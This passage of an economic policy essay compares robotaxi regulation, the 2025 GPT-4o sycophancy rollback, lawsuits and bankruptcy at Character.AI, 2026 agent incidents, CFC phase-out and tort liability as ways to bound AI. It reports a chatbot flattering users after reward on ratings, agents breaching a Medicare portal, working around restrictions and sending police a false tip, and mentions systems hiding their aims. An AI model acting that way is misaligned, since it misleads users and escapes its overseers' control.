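Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took three minutes of a worker's time at $40 an hour, the help cost about 8 cents a ride. Paying staff to wait between calls would raise that cost several times over, but it would still be a small part of a fare. Empty driving is a much bigger inefficiency, since 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove had no passenger aboard.

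Waymo has not yet made a profit. The Alphabet division that contains it took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to Fortune's Hong. The division includes other businesses, but most of its revenue comes from self-driving services and internet access. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February based on the profit they expect it to make. Waymo could afford to go slowly because Alphabet and outside investors kept funding it, and a company with less patient owners might have run out of money.

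Cruise's loss came early enough to change behaviour. The state acted within weeks of one severe injury, when Cruise had only a few hundred cars on the road. GM's shareholders bore most of the financial loss, and Waymo gained when its main American rival left the market. But two companies are a small sample, and Waymo had a long head start, so the case supports only the narrower conclusion that a firm which depends on official permission can lose its whole business over an accident for which it pays almost nothing in court.

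### Chatbots that please their users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that it praised terrible ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had been holding flattery in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

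Gao and colleagues found this pattern in the laboratory, where optimizing a proxy eventually lowered the true reward. OpenAI could fix the fault easily because it ran the model on its own computers and could restore the old version for everyone. Users could also see the fault within hours. Advice that slowly made people more dependent or deluded would have been much harder to spot.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. Many missed GPT-4o's warmth. A company that makes its chatbot less pleasing may therefore lose customers, even if some of those customers would be better off with the change.

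Families and governments have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable people. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update came out, so his family's case is about the earlier version of GPT-4o.

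Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

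Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, faced similar claims earlier. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, but they were settled before a trial could test them. Nolan reports that Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, with no admission of liability in the court filings.

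| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A reward based on user ratings helped make GPT-4o too flattering | OpenAI's own finding |
| ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety | Alleged by nine states |
| Character.AI's chatbots contributed to deaths and self-harm | Alleged; several cases settled without an admission |
| Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month by August 2026 | Its chief executive's statement to the bankruptcy court |

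### Who paid at Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. At first this looks like the tail loss that advocates of bounded systems warn about, in which a firm chases engagement until lawsuits ruin it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

Character.AI also had the more ordinary problem of spending more than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's statement, which 404 Media first reported. The company's income from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026, it spent about $7 million a month on computing and $2.5 million a month on staff. At that rate, it would have lost money even in a month with record income and no legal bills.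 Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its difficulties but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

The people who gained most from Character.AI had already taken their money out when Garcia sued. About two months earlier, in August 2024, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors were to receive $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the share value at the company's $1 billion valuation. One founder, Noam Shazeer, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars (Shibu, 2024, *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*).

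Two years later, Character.AI was in bankruptcy and worth much less. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bid for the platform is worth just over $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the two bids come to about 2% of the Google deal.

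According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, the buyer can run the chatbots without taking on the old lawsuits, and people with claims against the company will have to share the proceeds with its other creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy.

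The lawsuits still changed the product. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and before any trial, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. The families' lawyers also named Google as a defendant, arguing that the founders had developed the underlying technology there, so the settlement involved a company with far more money. But the lawsuits came too late to affect what the founders and early investors earned.

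### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The agent incidents of 2026 did less direct harm. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

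Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It described the impact as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the department objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

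Nobody obviously profited from these actions. The Australian government had to investigate a breach it had not caused, and the Philadelphia police had to deal with a false lead. The greatest harm to OpenAI may come from tighter regulation in Australia, which would also apply to competitors whose agents had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is an alignment tax, because a test on a copy of a website can miss problems that appear only on the real one, and building good copies takes time. But the suspension applied to testing, and a firm gives up testing convenience more readily than sales. A similar limit on a product that customers were already using would better show how much Anthropic would give up for control.

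These incidents could be useful warnings because they revealed a fault before it caused a large loss. Their value depends on how quickly somebody notices them. The government learned of the Medicare breach three months after it happened, and an agent that repeated the same mistake every day would make it about 90 times in that period. Hidden faults also distort competition, because the benefits of a careless agent appear in a firm's figures immediately, while the costs appear only after somebody traces the damage.

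### Whether the substitutes for CFCs came first

Tang compared unbounded AI systems to Freon, DuPont's brand name for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. plex said that companies gave up CFCs because they had reasonably good replacements and switching didn't cost them much. Tang replied that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted CFCs, set a deadline first, which forced companies to develop the replacements.

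| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their theory that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1975 | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs if credible evidence shows they are harmful |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| Around 1980 | DuPont largely abandons its research on substitutes |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
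| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990–1991 | ICI and DuPont open the first commercial plants for HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant |
| 1990 and 1992 | Governments agree to end production in rich countries by 2000, then by 1996 |

plex is right about spray cans. They accounted for about half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and manufacturers could already use butane, propane or a simple pump. The hydrocarbon gases were cheaper than CFCs, although they were flammable. American companies made the change without much trouble years before the treaty. Europe still used large amounts of CFCs in spray cans in 1987, so it could make much of the first 50% cut with methods that already existed.

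CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, car air conditioners and electronics. Chemists had identified HFC-134a as a possible refrigerant in the 1970s, but nobody made it in commercial quantities. DuPont expected substitutes to cost several times as much as CFCs. The substitutes also needed years of toxicity tests, and existing compressors needed new lubricants to work with HFC-134a. Customers would not pay more for a product that did the same job, so DuPont shelved most of its research around 1980, when the prospect of further American regulation faded.

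The industry's statements support Tang on this point. In 1986 DuPont said it could have CFC substitutes ready in about five years if regulation or the market gave it a reason to develop them. That year the main American trade group accepted a limit on the growth of CFC production but still opposed deep cuts. European producers resisted for longer, and some suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. DuPont had candidate substitutes, but no factory that could supply them.

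Companies spent more on substitutes for CFCs after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. DuPont's budget for them rose from about $5 million in 1986 to about $30 million in 1988. Within months of the signing, fourteen chemical companies began sharing the cost of toxicity tests. In early 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent based on citrus peel instead of a CFC that electronics firms had thought essential. Northern Telecom, a Canadian equipment maker, later reported spending about $1 million to stop using the same CFC and saving about $4 million.

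Tang's argument is therefore stronger for most uses outside spray cans. The chemistry was known, but manufacturers turned it into products because of the deadline. plex is right that the cost was modest. If, in round numbers, a refrigerator contains 200 grams of CFC at $1.50 a kilogram and the substitute costs $6 a kilogram, the price of the gas quadruples, but the refrigerator costs only 90 cents more, plus the expense of redesigning the compressor.

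The treaty also made it easier for producers to agree. CFCs were a cheap commodity with expired patents, whereas a new refrigerant could sell for much more once CFCs were gone. Limits on supply raised the price of the remaining CFCs. In 1990 the United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals, at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs, which more than doubled their price and captured part of the producers' extra profit. By then the substitute was profitable to sell, which it had not been in 1980.

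Buyers of new equipment and owners of old air conditioners paid most of the cost, while almost everyone benefited. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites official American estimates from the late 1980s of $21 billion in costs to the country and about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had acted alone. The rule came in time to prevent most of the harm. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s, and many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which a 2016 amendment restricts.

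### How the cases compare

plex's broader objection was that nobody has ever held back a technology as important to the economy and to national strategy as AI. The four cases differ in how much money was at stake, how easily outsiders could see the problem and how many producers a rule had to reach.

| Case | Money at stake | Ease of detection | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, 2023 | Large hopes, no profit | High after a crash; Cruise's account was incomplete | Two main ones in San Francisco |
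| Chatbots | Large for OpenAI; losses at Character.AI | Flattery is easy to see; its effect on one person is hard to prove | A few large developers and many small apps |
| AI agents | Large and growing | Low; outsiders learned of incidents months later | A few leading developers, many users |
| CFCs | About 2% of DuPont's sales | High; instruments find the gas in the air | Five in the United States; DuPont made about a quarter of world supply |

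CFCs differ from AI most in profit. DuPont could lose its entire CFC business and remain one of the world's largest chemical companies. World sales of CFCs in the mid-1980s were probably under $2 billion a year. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone, mostly on technical infrastructure for AI, according to Fortune's Hong. If unbounded AI systems earned more than bounded ones, a government that wanted to restrict them could face far stronger opposition than CFC regulators did.

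Detection was also unusually easy for CFCs, because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. An AI system's lack of limits leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors can see a large data centre but can't tell from outside what goals the systems inside it pursue.

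The small number of producers is more encouraging. A few companies build the most capable AI models, much as a few made most of the CFCs, so a rule on developers would apply to few companies. But it would miss some of the systems in use, because customers can loosen an agent's permissions and anyone can modify a model whose weights are available to download.

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries a reason to join, because members could not trade CFCs with non-members. Similar restrictions could work for AI where bounded firms control something that others need, such as advanced chips or access to customers. Unlike refrigerator makers in 1980, most AI customers can already buy the substitute, because today's agents come with limits. But they can't yet know whether bounded agents will still do the job as well as unbounded systems when those become more capable.

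### What liability can and cannot collect

Legal liability makes an owner count harm to others as a cost. In principle, it can make a safer system more profitable without anyone specifying how the system should work. It works best when accidents are frequent enough to measure, victims can prove what caused them, and the owner can pay.

Suppose an accident has a chance p of happening each year and causes a loss L. If victims can prove their case with probability q and the firm has assets A, the firm's expected payment is

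$$p \times q \times \min(L, A)$$

Suppose a safeguard costs $300,000 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a $100 million loss. It saves society an expected $1 million a year. But a firm with $20 million in assets can lose only that much, so the safeguard saves it just $200,000 a year, even if victims always win in court, and the firm does better without it. The firm needs at least $30 million in assets before the safeguard covers its cost, or $60 million if victims can prove their case only half the time.

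A firm with $20 million can lose no more than that, whether it causes $20 million or $20 billion in damage. Insurance can help if the law requires it and insurers will sell enough of it, but many insurers have been excluding AI risks. Even unlimited legal liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company fully liable for the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima and required it to have cover of 120 billion yen. The government later estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times as much. The government took control of the company and provided much of the money, so taxpayers and electricity customers shared the cost.

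In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes collecting part of the cost of a disaster in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger loss, which nobody could pay for if it happened. For example, if the same kind of carelessness led to 50 small accidents for every $10 billion disaster, each small accident would add $200 million in punitive damages. An incident like the Medicare breach could then be expensive even though it did little direct harm.

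This would give large developers a strong reason to prevent small accidents. But a charge of $200 million is more than Character.AI's assets, so small firms would need compulsory insurance. Courts would also have to estimate how close an incident came to a disaster, with very little data. And developers would pay nothing under this method for a system that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, which is how plex expects a system capable of hiding its aims to behave.

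As the possible loss from an AI system grows, the damages its owner can expect to pay rise until the loss equals the firm's total assets, then stay level. They fall to zero for the largest losses, because the owner would never pay damages if the system killed everyone or brought down the government that runs the courts. An owner who cares about survival would still want to avoid such an outcome, but one who believes a rival will cause it anyway has less reason to hold back, as in the race models.

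For losses of that size, a rule has to work before the harm occurs. California could suspend Cruise's permits without proving damages or checking how much money GM had, and the Montreal Protocol cut CFC production before most of the expected cancers had developed. Both rules still depended on a visible warning while there was time to act: a badly injured woman in the first case and a hole in the ozone layer in the second.
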